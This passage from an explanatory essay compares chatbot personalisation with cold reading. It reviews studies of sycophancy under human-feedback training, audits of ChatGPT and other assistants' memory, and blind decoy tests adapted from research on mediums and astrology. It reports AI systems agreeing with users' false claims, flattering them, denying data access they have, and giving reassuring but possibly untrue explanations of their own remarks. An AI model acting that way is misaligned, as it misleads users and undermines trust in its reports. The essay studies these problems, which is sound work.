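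The most closely related research is on sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear even when it is inaccurate. But sycophantic replies can be specific to the user. If a chatbot praises a man's reckless plan to remortgage his house and open a bakery in Leeds, that praise applies to almost nobody else. Evidence that ratings reward agreement therefore supports only half of the conjecture. Testing the other half, about Barnum statements, would require counting such statements before and after training, which the sycophancy studies don't do.

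The evidence about agreement looked strong at first. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in one Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

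In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined that dataset (HH-RLHF) and two others. They used a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user, then compared the replies people preferred with the ones they rejected.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
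| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing models) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is proper, because a reply ought to agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say this weakens the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter, and on average it does. But when Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. People most want to feel understood in conversations about quarrels and relationships, and there the conjecture fits the Chatbot Arena users well but does not fit the Community Alignment raters at all. The paid raters, whom Bjarnason blamed, showed a gap of only 3 points on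 such claims.

A modest preference can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training magnifies it. In a simplified version of their model, all replies that agree with a false claim earn one reward and all replies that correct it earn another. If raters prefer the agreeing reply with probability q, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

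odds after training = odds before × [q / (1 − q)]^β

Here β is how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards and away from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and raters prefer agreement 55% of the time. The trained model will agree 34% of the time with β at 1, 54% with β at 5, and 76% with β at 10. If raters instead prefer the correction 55% of the time, the same formula with β at 5 lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. Human ratings can therefore make the model more or less likely to agree with a false claim. A model that almost never agreed with the claim originally will change little under moderate pressure.

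Shapira and colleagues report that reward gaps of this kind were common in their experiments and shifted models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

Developers now also use language models as raters, and the instructions written for these raters can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of criteria, and again with criteria that favoured the opposite value. Models trained with the original criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the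 time, compared with 37.9% for neutral criteria and 36.9% for the opposing criteria. Replacing neutral criteria with opposing ones therefore reduced sycophancy by about one percentage point, which is slight evidence that training can cure it.

The differences between finished products are more encouraging. On 3,298 test messages, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across 14 commercial and open models, and some Claude models were close to zero. Companies don't disclose enough about their training to show what caused these differences, but a chatbot evidently doesn't have to be sycophantic to be usable.

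### What the user brings to the flattery

The user's manner affects how much the models agree. The 14 models agreed inappropriately with 14% of the test messages that signalled the most openness to disagreement and 34% of those that signalled the least. Similarly, a cold reader drops a topic when the client folds her arms.

Information about the user can increase agreement further. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, also checks for a kind of sycophancy in which the model confirms a memory it doesn't have, much as the psychic did when saying "that's right" about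 the head injuries.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, asking about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to have behaved badly. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

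The students' full conversations raised the rates of the first three models much less, by 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profiles, mattered more than the information in them. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since conversations with no personal content raised Gemini's rate by 9 points.

The students also rated how closely the model's explanations of political topics matched their own views. Access to a student's chats brought the explanations closer to those views only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. In those cases, the ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Mulholland's character reader likewise had to work out that the widow wanted to accept the proposal before he could tell her to go ahead.

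## When the system already holds data about the user

Cold reading explains how a speaker with no information about someone can seem well informed. That explanation isn't needed when the speaker already has the information, as a hot reader does after researching the client.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, shows what a chat system can do with stored data. In one example, a diver asks what to buy to use TTL, a way of setting flash automatically, "for my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist. With memory, it names the diver's camera, waterproof housing and two models of flash, and recommends a trigger that fits. This answer is too specific to be a Barnum statement, nothing in the question points to a brand of housing, and ChatGPT made no guesses for the diver to react to.

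A correct remark can be strong evidence that the system has the fact on file. Suppose the remark would fit one person in 1,000, and the user thinks there is only a 20% chance that the system has the fact. If the system would certainly be right with the file and would be guessing without it, a correct remark raises that chance to 99.6%. But she should first consider what she has just typed, because cues in it can make a guess much more likely to be right than one in 1,000.

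Stored data doesn't account for every sentence in a reply. The compliments around Willison's two projects, for example, were padding. Also, not every use of stored data is hot reading. In another of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore around the user's "known constraints" and advises against food halls on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user can tell that this comes from something she said before. If ChatGPT had instead told her that she seemed to value her personal space, the same stored fact would have looked like a judgement of her character.

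### How the data gets in

Personal data can reach the context window by several routes other than the current conversation.

| Route | Example | Why the user may not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | A knee operation she mentioned in spring | The system saved it without being asked |
| Past chats | The name of her daughter's school | It came up in an unrelated conversation |
| Custom instructions | Her job title | She typed it into the settings long ago |
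| Location and device details | The town she is in | She never typed it at all |
| Connected mail and files | A flight booking | She connected her mail for another purpose |
| Web search on her name | Her employer | She gave only her name |

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI says that with memory on, ChatGPT may also create new memories while it works with a connected app, although some sensitive sources block this. A booking that ChatGPT read in March to fill in an expenses form could therefore come up in June, in a conversation about holidays.

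Some of the data comes from outside any conversation. Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, uses the person's location, which Meta gets from device settings or from their activity across its products. It also uses the age and gender in their profile, and interests based on the posts and advertisements they look at. Meta is now adding data from outside businesses, such as shopping activity, according to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*. People can turn this off with the "Activity from other businesses" setting. If they don't, a suggestion about running shoes that seems well judged may be based on a shop's records.

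A name can be enough to find out a good deal about someone with a public career. Bing's summary of Martin Bryant's work, which Eden discussed, is an example. ChatGPT may use the name on the user's account when it is relevant, so the user may not have to give it. However, OpenAI describes only a milder link between memory and web search, in which remembered details such as location or diet can refine a search for a restaurant.

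### What ChatGPT, Dots and Muse keep and show

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, the system wrote a list of notes during conversations. OpenAI now compares using that version to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and selects what to remember. The 2026 version relies mainly on this process and updates its notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Some users can still switch back to the old list.

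The change makes it harder to trace a remark to its source. Willison could compare ChatGPT's flattery with a short list of notes. Users now get a memory summary, which OpenAI says may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. A list of sources may appear under a personalised reply, but it may not include everything that shaped the reply. Users can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the original source.

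In 2024 OpenAI promised that temporary chats wouldn't use memory. They still don't create memories, but they can now use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Someone who remembers the old rule could easily mistake a stored fact for an inference.

Personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, need more access. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each has its own computer and works across the apps its user chooses to connect. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes using one for several days. It began without access to his other tools and asked for permission as tasks required it, at a pace he found natural. It also showed him a list of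 its recent activity, but all his exchanges with it were in one long conversation that he couldn't search. A user who wonders whether she told her dot about her divorce would have to scroll back to check.

Meta's agent, Muse, also came out in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that Muse makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person "only mentioned once", such as a friend's dietary restrictions. People are especially likely to forget mentioning such details, so Muse may seem to have intuited them. Users decide which apps Muse can reach and can tell it to forget specific things. Meta says it doesn't share their conversations with its advertising systems. Muse also shows a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, but this may not show which stored fact led to a particular sentence.

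### What the user said and what the system concluded

A system's notes can contain things the user never said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes memory from inference. A system uses memory when it stores pieces of what the user said, word for word or in paraphrase, and brings them back later. It makes an inference when it draws a conclusion the user didn't state.

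In the paper's example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. The system could store the fact that she asked for sick leave as a memory. She hasn't described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model could plausibly infer something about all three from how workplaces operate and how people write to their bosses.

Monteiro and colleagues describe this as two steps, extracting facts from messages and then drawing conclusions from those facts. They built a research tool that does both, and illustrate it with a longer version of the sick-leave request. The user says she woke up with a fever again and can still send some work to a client tonight. The tool infers that she may have an ongoing health problem and may feel under pressure to work while ill. It gives the second conclusion a confidence of 78%.

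A stored conclusion becomes prior access for every later conversation. If "again" only meant that her toddler keeps bringing home colds, a note about an ongoing health problem would be wrong, and a later reply could treat it as something she had said. She would find an inference harder to check than a record of something she said, because none of her old messages contains it. In a small trial by Sun and colleagues, most models kept adding inferred facts to their notes, which suggests that such a mistake could happen in practice.

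### What audits have found

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT's older memory tool had saved. The entries came from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who donated data they had requested under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law.

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT apparently wrote the other 96% unasked. OpenAI's own history, however, describes the same tool as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health data in ChatGPT's logs and memory, found that loose keyword matching counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands, while strict matching missed commands with typing errors. Such errors are very unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

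Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries. It labelled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 52% as containing psychological information, such as feelings, goals and beliefs. One entry recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". If ChatGPT brought that up months later, it would sound like insight into her character. The researchers judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what users had said.

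The memories of 35% of participants included health information, although OpenAI says ChatGPT is trained not to save health details unless the user asks. The study's percentages imply about 90 health entries, compared with 84 detected requests to save something on any subject. Unless nearly every request was about health, ChatGPT was saving some of this information without being asked. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o's classifications agreed with the human annotators' only 74% of the time.

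Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five newer assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people, using a list of 83 personal attributes, and had them mention these facts in ordinary conversation without asking the assistants to remember anything. They chose unusual values for the attributes so that the assistants were unlikely to guess them. Then, with access to past chats off and only persistent memory on, they looked for the facts on the memory page, in the answer to a general question such as what the assistant remembered, and in the answers to specific questions about each attribute.

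| Share of the 83 attributes | On the memory page | In the general answer | In specific answers | In any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| Replika, a companion app | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |

The last column is a minimum, because an assistant may hold facts that it never revealed. ChatGPT's memory page showed only half of the facts that turned up anywhere. Asking it in general terms what it remembered revealed even less. Its answers left out 57 of the 83 attributes, but it had stored at least 41 (72%) of those.

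Text that a user pastes in can also end up in memory, so the system may later draw on an email that the user barely read. When the conversations included pasted material with phrases such as "remember this", which a forwarded email might contain, the share of attributes stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude.

Deleting everything worked well for some assistants and badly for others. ChatGPT gave the correct fact in 35% of its answers to specific questions before deletion and 27% after. Copilot's rate fell from 25% to 24%, Claude's from 10% to under 1%, and Gemini's from 10% to zero, although Gemini still revealed a few facts when the researchers asked indirectly. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to propagate, so delay may explain part of ChatGPT's result. A user who thinks she has erased her data will find the next accurate remark especially impressive.

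### When an assistant is wrong about its own access

When a user asks an assistant whether it has some piece of data, the answer can be false. In April 2023, users of My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, posted conversations in which it denied having access to their location and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. Snap, which runs the app, explained that My AI could use location data if the user had already given Snapchat access to it.

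Jarin and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in 2026. Copilot did not reveal a fictional user's age when asked directly, but did when given a task. Replika left some health details out of its answers to direct questions but included them every time it responded to a task. Withholding a fact isn't the same as denying it, and an assistant may have good reasons to be careful with health information. But a user who asks for a fact, doesn't get it and later sees it in a reply will probably conclude that the system has just worked it out.

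An assistant can contradict itself like this even if nobody designed it to deceive. The surrounding software helps determine what information the model has for each reply. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context is likely to improve the response. Similarly, the software may fetch a location when a user asks for a nearby restaurant but not when the user asks whether the system knows their location. The model may then have no location in its context window when it writes the denial. It may also be repeating what people have written about earlier chatbots, many of which couldn't access a user's location.

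OpenAI's *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* cautions that ChatGPT can't observe how its own systems are running. It can often tell which features are active in a conversation, but when it writes "I don't currently have access to memory", it is reasoning from the conversation so far and hasn't run a check. OpenAI recommends testing memory by asking ChatGPT to save a note. If ChatGPT keeps saying that a feature is unavailable when it should be available, the user can tell it "You now have access to memory". Because the user can change ChatGPT's statement by contradicting it, the statement is poor evidence about the system's settings.

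An assistant's explanation of a particular remark has the same weakness. Suppose a user asks how it knew that she has a sister. The model generates new text that plausibly follows her question. It can use the earlier conversation, but it has no record of which words in the context window led to the remark, and a stored note that the software loaded for that reply may no longer be there. The model could answer "You mentioned her earlier" or "I was only guessing" regardless of which is true. If the user sounds alarmed, a sycophantic model may give the more reassuring answer.

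An explanation is more useful if it points to something the user can look up, such as a message from last March. If she finds the message, she knows the system could have got the fact from her. If she doesn't, the fact may still have come from a deleted chat, an email or her profile.

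## Testing whether a system knows the person or only seems to

When Hyman was reading palms, the mentalist Stanley Saks suggested that he give some clients the opposite of what their lines indicated. If the lines contained information about the clients, the reversed readings should have been less successful. Hyman writes that, to his "surprise and horror", they were as successful as ever.

He tried this with only a few clients and reports no scores. He also knew which readings he had reversed, and may have worked harder at those. Even without these problems, the trial would show only that his clients' satisfaction didn't depend on their palms. He could still see their age, clothes and reactions, so a reversed reading could have been quite accurate.

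The same approach works for a chat system. A user can change something that might affect the system's description of her, such as the stored data or a detail in her messages, and see whether the description changes. She can also check whether the description fits somebody else just as well.

### Blind tests of mediums and astrologers

To test mediums, researchers have mixed each client's reading with readings for other people, then asked the client, known as a sitter, to judge them all without knowing which is hers. A sitter who knows can look for ways to make her own reading fit. *A Critique of Schwartz et al.'s After-Death Communication Studies* (Wiseman and O'Keeffe, 2001) raises this objection to experiments that the media had reported as scientific proof of life after death.

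O'Keeffe and Wiseman later ran a blind test of their own and found no evidence of genuine ability (*Testing alleged mediumship*, 2005). According to *Testing mediums* (Jarrett, 2005), five mediums each gave an hour-long reading for each of five sitters. Mediums and sitters never met and sat in separate rooms, so the mediums couldn't use the sitters' clothes or reactions as clues. The sitters then rated how well each statement from all 25 readings applied to them. Each sitter had one reading a day for five days, so a mention of the weekday couldn't reveal whom a reading was for. With one exception, the intended sitter found a reading's statements less fitting than the other sitters did. Some statements, such as "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?", got high ratings whoever they were for.

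Other blind tests have favoured the mediums. In *Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* (Beischel et al., 2015), 58 sitters each chose between their own reading and one decoy. Guessing would give about 29 correct choices on average. They made 38, which would happen by luck about once in a hundred tries. The researchers think a "non-local source" is the most likely explanation. That is a very large claim to rest on nine extra correct choices, though parapsychologists can cite other positive studies. *Testing Telepathy in the Medium/Proxy-Sitter Dyad* lists several and criticises O'Keeffe and Wiseman's protocol, although both camps use blind judging.

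Some of these experiments also replace the sitter during the reading. In *Electrocortical activity associated with subjective communication with the deceased*, a stand-in who hadn't known the dead person sat with the medium, so the medium couldn't get information about that person from the stand-in. The medium still received the dead person's first name. The researchers considered this too little to bias the answers, but a first name can hint at age, since women named Mildred and Kayla were probably born decades apart. Decoy readings should therefore match the real one on anything the medium already knows.

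*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) reports an experiment that Carlson designed with astrologers' help and published in *Nature* in 1985. Astrologers wrote a personality description of each volunteer from a chart of the sky at the time and place of birth. Each volunteer then received three descriptions, including their own, and picked the one that fitted best. The astrologers predicted that at least half would pick correctly. Volunteers also took the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with 480 true-or-false items, and tried to pick out their own results from three graphs of scores. Carlson paired each volunteer with a control, who chose among descriptions of other people and was scored as correct for picking the volunteer's.

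| Who chose | What they chose from | People | Picked the "correct" one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Astrological descriptions | 83 | 34% |
| Controls | Astrological descriptions | 94 | 45% |
| Volunteers | CPI profiles | 56 | 45% |
| Controls | CPI profiles | 50 | 42% |

Guessing would give 33%. The volunteers did no better than that with the astrological descriptions. The controls scored higher, which Carlson attributes to chance. Astrology can't explain their score, because none of the descriptions was about them. The controls matter most for the CPI, where they picked the same profiles almost as often as the volunteers did. Without that comparison, the volunteers' 45% would look like faint recognition, since guessers would do so well only about one time in twenty.

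Carlson drew no conclusion about astrology from these choices, because people who can't recognise their own results from an established personality test might also fail to recognise an accurate description by an astrologer. At his request, Harrison Gough, who created the CPI, searched for any earlier experiment in which people had recognised accurate descriptions of themselves, but found none.

The other half of Carlson's experiment didn't rely on people recognising themselves. Astrologers received a birth chart and three CPI profiles, and tried to say which profile belonged to the person with that chart. They were right for 34% of 116 charts, and no more often when they rated the match as close. (Critics have since reanalysed his data and put the astrologers marginally above chance.)

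### Decoy profiles

O'Keeffe and Wiseman suggested that their method could also test claims that aren't paranormal, and it adapts easily to chat systems. Each participant gives the system the same prompt and gets a profile of a fixed length. The system can't ask follow-up questions, so it can't fish for clues. A helper removes names and other giveaways and mixes each profile with four decoys. The participant rates all five from 1 to 5, and neither she nor the person who hands her the profiles knows which one is hers.

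The measure is the mean rating people give their own profiles minus the mean rating they give the decoys. In this invented example, five people rate their own profiles (in bold) and one another's.

| Rater | Asha's profile | Bill's | Chen's | Dora's | Emil's | Own minus decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | **4** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Bill | 4 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Chen | 4 | 5 | **4** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
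| Dora | 4 | 5 | 4 | **4** | 4 | −0.25 |
| Emil | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | **4** | +0.25 |

People give their own profiles 4.2 on average, about what Forer's students gave his sketch, but they give the decoys 4.1. Bill gave his own profile a 5, but Asha, Chen and Dora gave it a 5 too, so his rating is weak evidence that the system understands him. Of the 25 ratings, 22 are 4 or higher, and five of those are for the rater's own profile. Learning that someone gave a profile at least a 4 therefore raises the chance that it is their own from 20% to just 23%.

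Suppose a blunter system's descriptions are rated 3.6 by the people they describe and 2.1 by everyone else. Its users are less pleased, but the 1.5-point difference shows that it has captured far more of what sets them apart. Subtracting the decoy ratings removes the credit for statements that are true of nearly everyone, so the difference mostly reflects how well the system describes what is distinctive about each person, at least as people see themselves.

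Participants can also pick the profile they think is theirs. If 20 people each pick from five profiles, guessing would produce 4 correct picks on average, and 8 or more about 3% of the time. A test this small will often miss modest knowledge of the person. If the profiles were good enough for people to recognise their own 40% of the time, 20 people would make 8 or more correct picks in only 58% of tests.

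The decoys need to be as flattering as the real profile because, as Lee showed, people find kind predictions more believable than unkind ones. They should also describe people similar to the user. If Bill is a programmer and the decoys describe four nurses, he will find his own profile at once, but this shows only that the profile included his job, which he had probably told the system. To test for insight, the helper should delete from the real profile everything the user stated outright, or add the same facts to the decoys.

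No published study appears to have asked chatbot users to pick out their own profile from an unlabelled set that included strangers' profiles. The trial by Matšenas and colleagues included no strangers' profiles, and the study of inferences by Monteiro and colleagues included no decoys.

Researchers have run a related test on the models themselves, by giving a model another user's history and measuring how much worse it does. *PRIME* (2025) found that performance dropped on every measure after such a swap, and took this as evidence that its system captures the individual. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows why that doesn't follow, using a model that sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user's history.

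| History the model received | Articles sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The model's performance fell by 10 percentage points when it was given a random user's history instead of the user's own. The random histories were mostly about other topics, so this drop isn't strong evidence that the model had learned about individual users. When the replacement articles matched the originals in category and content, the drop was about one point. For users who weren't in the training data, using their own history instead of a similar user's improved performance by 0.65 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. This was a small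 model on a narrow task, so the numbers won't carry over to ChatGPT, but a decoy test with random strangers would also mix the effect of a different topic with the effect of a different person.

### A fresh account with the memory off

Decoys can show that a profile contains information about its subject, but not whether the system inferred it or had it stored. To tell which, the user can turn the memory off or, better, ask somebody else to send exactly the same message from a new account. If the striking remark appears again, the system didn't need her stored data to produce it, and if it never does, stored data probably supplied it. Replies vary, so she should try several times each way. She should also check that the memory is off, since ChatGPT's temporary chats can now use existing memories.

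In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025), 331 people wrote a marketing campaign with an AI assistant. Some had a generic assistant, and others had one with a profile of them drawn from a survey and an interview. About 90% of those with a personalised assistant felt it was tailored to their preferences, but so did 72% of those with the generic one. People were thus only about 1.24 times as likely to feel this way when the assistant had their profile. If a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an assistant has her profile, feeling that it is tailored to her justifies raising that estimate only to 55%.

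In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed their relationships with a model for five days. The model had either no personal information (the control group), summaries of their earlier sessions (the memory group), or a summary of a long survey they had filled in (the survey group). Afterwards, the memory and survey groups felt more than the control group that the model knew them and tailored its replies. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations for the memory group and 0.79 for the survey group. If the ratings were bell-shaped, a random member of the memory group would give a higher rating than a random member of the control group about 68% of the time. For the survey group, it would be about 71%.

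People can partly tell when a model has information about them, but all three groups felt almost equally close to it. Average closeness scores were 4.16 without personal information, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. Closeness also grew at about the same rate in every group over the five days, so feeling closer to a chatbot over time isn't a reliable sign that it is learning about the user.

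In the trial's first session, the memory group's model had nothing to remember, but it was already instructed to personalise. People in that group were less inclined to take its advice than the control group, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the different instructions may explain this. A memory setting in a commercial system may likewise change the system's instructions as well as its data. If so, comparing responses with the setting on and off can show a difference unrelated to the information stored about the user.

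Turning the memory off can also make it seem more useful than it is. In the news experiment, removing the histories from a model trained to use them lowered its score by 4.8 points, but a model trained without them scored only 2.3 points lower than the first model had with them. The first model did worse without histories because it had learned to rely on them.

Other researchers avoid relying on users' impressions by measuring how much personal information improves predictions. Some build "digital twins", models that answer survey questions as a particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports 72% accuracy, against 59% for random guessing. That accuracy is about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. But random guessing is too easy a baseline, because a model with no information about someone can still predict what most people answer. *Digital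 Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) adds stronger baselines.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed personal data | 0.748 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| Random guessing | 0.629 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over random guessing came without any information about the person, but the detailed data helped much more with ranking people by score. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), the models' answers also often stayed close to what people in general answer.

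Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, found a clearer benefit. Models predicted what people would say later in an interview, and another model graded each prediction against the real answer as 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Access to the earlier conversation and a screening questionnaire raised the average grade by 0.062 to 0.087, equivalent to moving about one answer in four or five up a grade. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gain reflects the topic of the interview. In a separate comparison, short notes of concrete facts predicted answers slightly better than notes about the person's traits (0.264 against 0.248). Facts such as what a user bought last month may therefore be more useful to a chatbot than a description of her character.

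### Changing one cue

If the system still makes a remark with its memory off, the next step is to find out whether anything in the message prompted it. When Blashki's assistant asked whether the child with the rash was a patient or a grandchild, his phrase "differential diagnosis" may have suggested a doctor. He could replace it with "possible causes" and send the question again from a fresh account. If the assistant then stopped mentioning patients, the phrase was probably the cue. If it still asked about grandchildren, the mention of a grandchild was a safe guess or came from some other detail.

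Replacing a cue is often more informative than deleting it. Suppose a chatbot gives prices in naira to a woman who has mentioned a bank in Lagos. If she replaces Lagos with Karachi and the prices switch to rupees, the chatbot was following the cue, even though its conclusion about her is now false. Hyman ran a similar test on palmistry by telling clients the opposite of what their palms supposedly showed, and they found the readings just as accurate.

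A reply that stays the same when one cue is changed doesn't prove the cue was irrelevant, because other cues may point the same way. Romanova and colleagues gradually replaced the six articles in each user's history with articles from another user. Replacing one or two changed the score by at most half a point, whoever the other user was. Replacing all six with a random user's articles lowered it by 10 points. Someone who tested each article separately would wrongly conclude that the history hardly mattered. So a user whose spelling, bank and slang all suggest Nigeria has to change all three together, then restore them one at a time, to see which ones affect the reply.

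*Less Is Personal* (2026) automates a similar comparison to decide which records a system should use. It measures how much a user's record helps the model and how much a record with similar content from another user would help. If the other user's record would help just as much, the original isn't really personal.

### Stored notes and base rates

A simpler check is to read the system's notes before asking it anything personal, as Willison advised. A user who reads them afterwards may already have decided that the answer was insightful. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers used a similar procedure. They had ChatGPT users open the memory log, invited them to paste a copy into the survey, and then had them ask ChatGPT set questions, each in a new chat.

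A system may have guessed a fact even if it appears in the notes, and a fact missing from the notes may be stored where the user can't see it. Notes can contain conclusions, so it helps to check the source of each one. Dash and colleagues compared each ChatGPT memory with the message that triggered it, then the rest of the conversation, and then the user's history. A note that matches nothing the user wrote is probably an inference or a mistake.

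The user can also score a profile claim by claim against base rates. Before judging whether the claims are true, she writes down what share of people like her each would fit. Say the shares for five claims are 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20%. They add up to 3, so a guesser would get three right on average. If the claims are independent, a guesser would get at least four right 29% of the time, so four correct claims are less impressive than they may feel.

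Estimating the shares is the hard part. Jarrett gives a scar on the left knee as an example of a claim that most people accept, but only 34% of Blackmore's respondents reported one. A decoy test can estimate each share, or base rate, as the proportion of strangers who accept the claim from somebody else's profile. People should rate the claims separately and in mixed order. Carlson asked his volunteers to judge each section of the astrological descriptions, but he had to discard those ratings because once volunteers preferred a description, they preferred nearly all its sections too.

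The tests work best in combination, because none of them separates all three sources of apparent knowledge by itself.

| Test | General statement | Inference from the current chat | Prior access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy profiles | Strangers accept it as readily | It fits its subject better, if the inference is right | It fits its subject better, if the data is right |
| Same message, memory off | It comes back | It comes back | It disappears, unless it is easy to guess |
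| One cue changed, memory off | It stays the same | It changes, unless other cues support it | It is absent either way |
| Stored notes read first | They may contain nothing relevant | They may contain nothing relevant | They often contain the fact, but may omit it |
| Claims scored against base rates | The base rate is high | The base rate may be low | The base rate may be low |

Stored conclusions count as prior access in this table. A reply may combine sources, so it makes sense to test each sentence that impressed the user rather than the whole reply.

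### True statements that fail the tests

People sometimes reject accurate statements about themselves. One of Carlson's explanations for the CPI result was that people avoided profiles with traits they didn't want to admit to. Harris and Greene's students also rated their real test results below a Barnum sketch. If a chatbot correctly tells a man that he interrupts people, he may rate that profile a 2 and a flattering decoy a 4, and the accurate observation will count against the chatbot.

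A decoy test of a chatbot therefore needs a second set of profiles that researchers already know to be accurate, such as plain-language summaries of each person's questionnaire answers. If people can't pick out their own summaries either, their failure to recognise the chatbot's profiles is weak evidence that those profiles are wrong. Researchers can also ask a close friend to choose the profile, since the friend's blind spots usually differ from the person's own. Or they can match profiles to independent records, as Carlson's astrologers tried to do.

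Facts that people don't know about themselves are harder to test. A chatbot might notice that a user's messages have become more repetitive over a year and infer that her memory is getting worse. She can't confirm this from her own impressions, and she may sincerely rate it as wrong. Strangers might reject the same statement just as firmly, so their ratings would match hers. Only outside evidence, such as a memory test at a clinic, could show whether the chatbot was right.

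## When apparent insight becomes manipulation

A cold reader or chat system that seems to understand a person can influence what that person decides, even if it doesn't understand them. Whether this influence is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about the definition.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. Good arguments do that too, so an account of manipulation has to explain the difference. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them.

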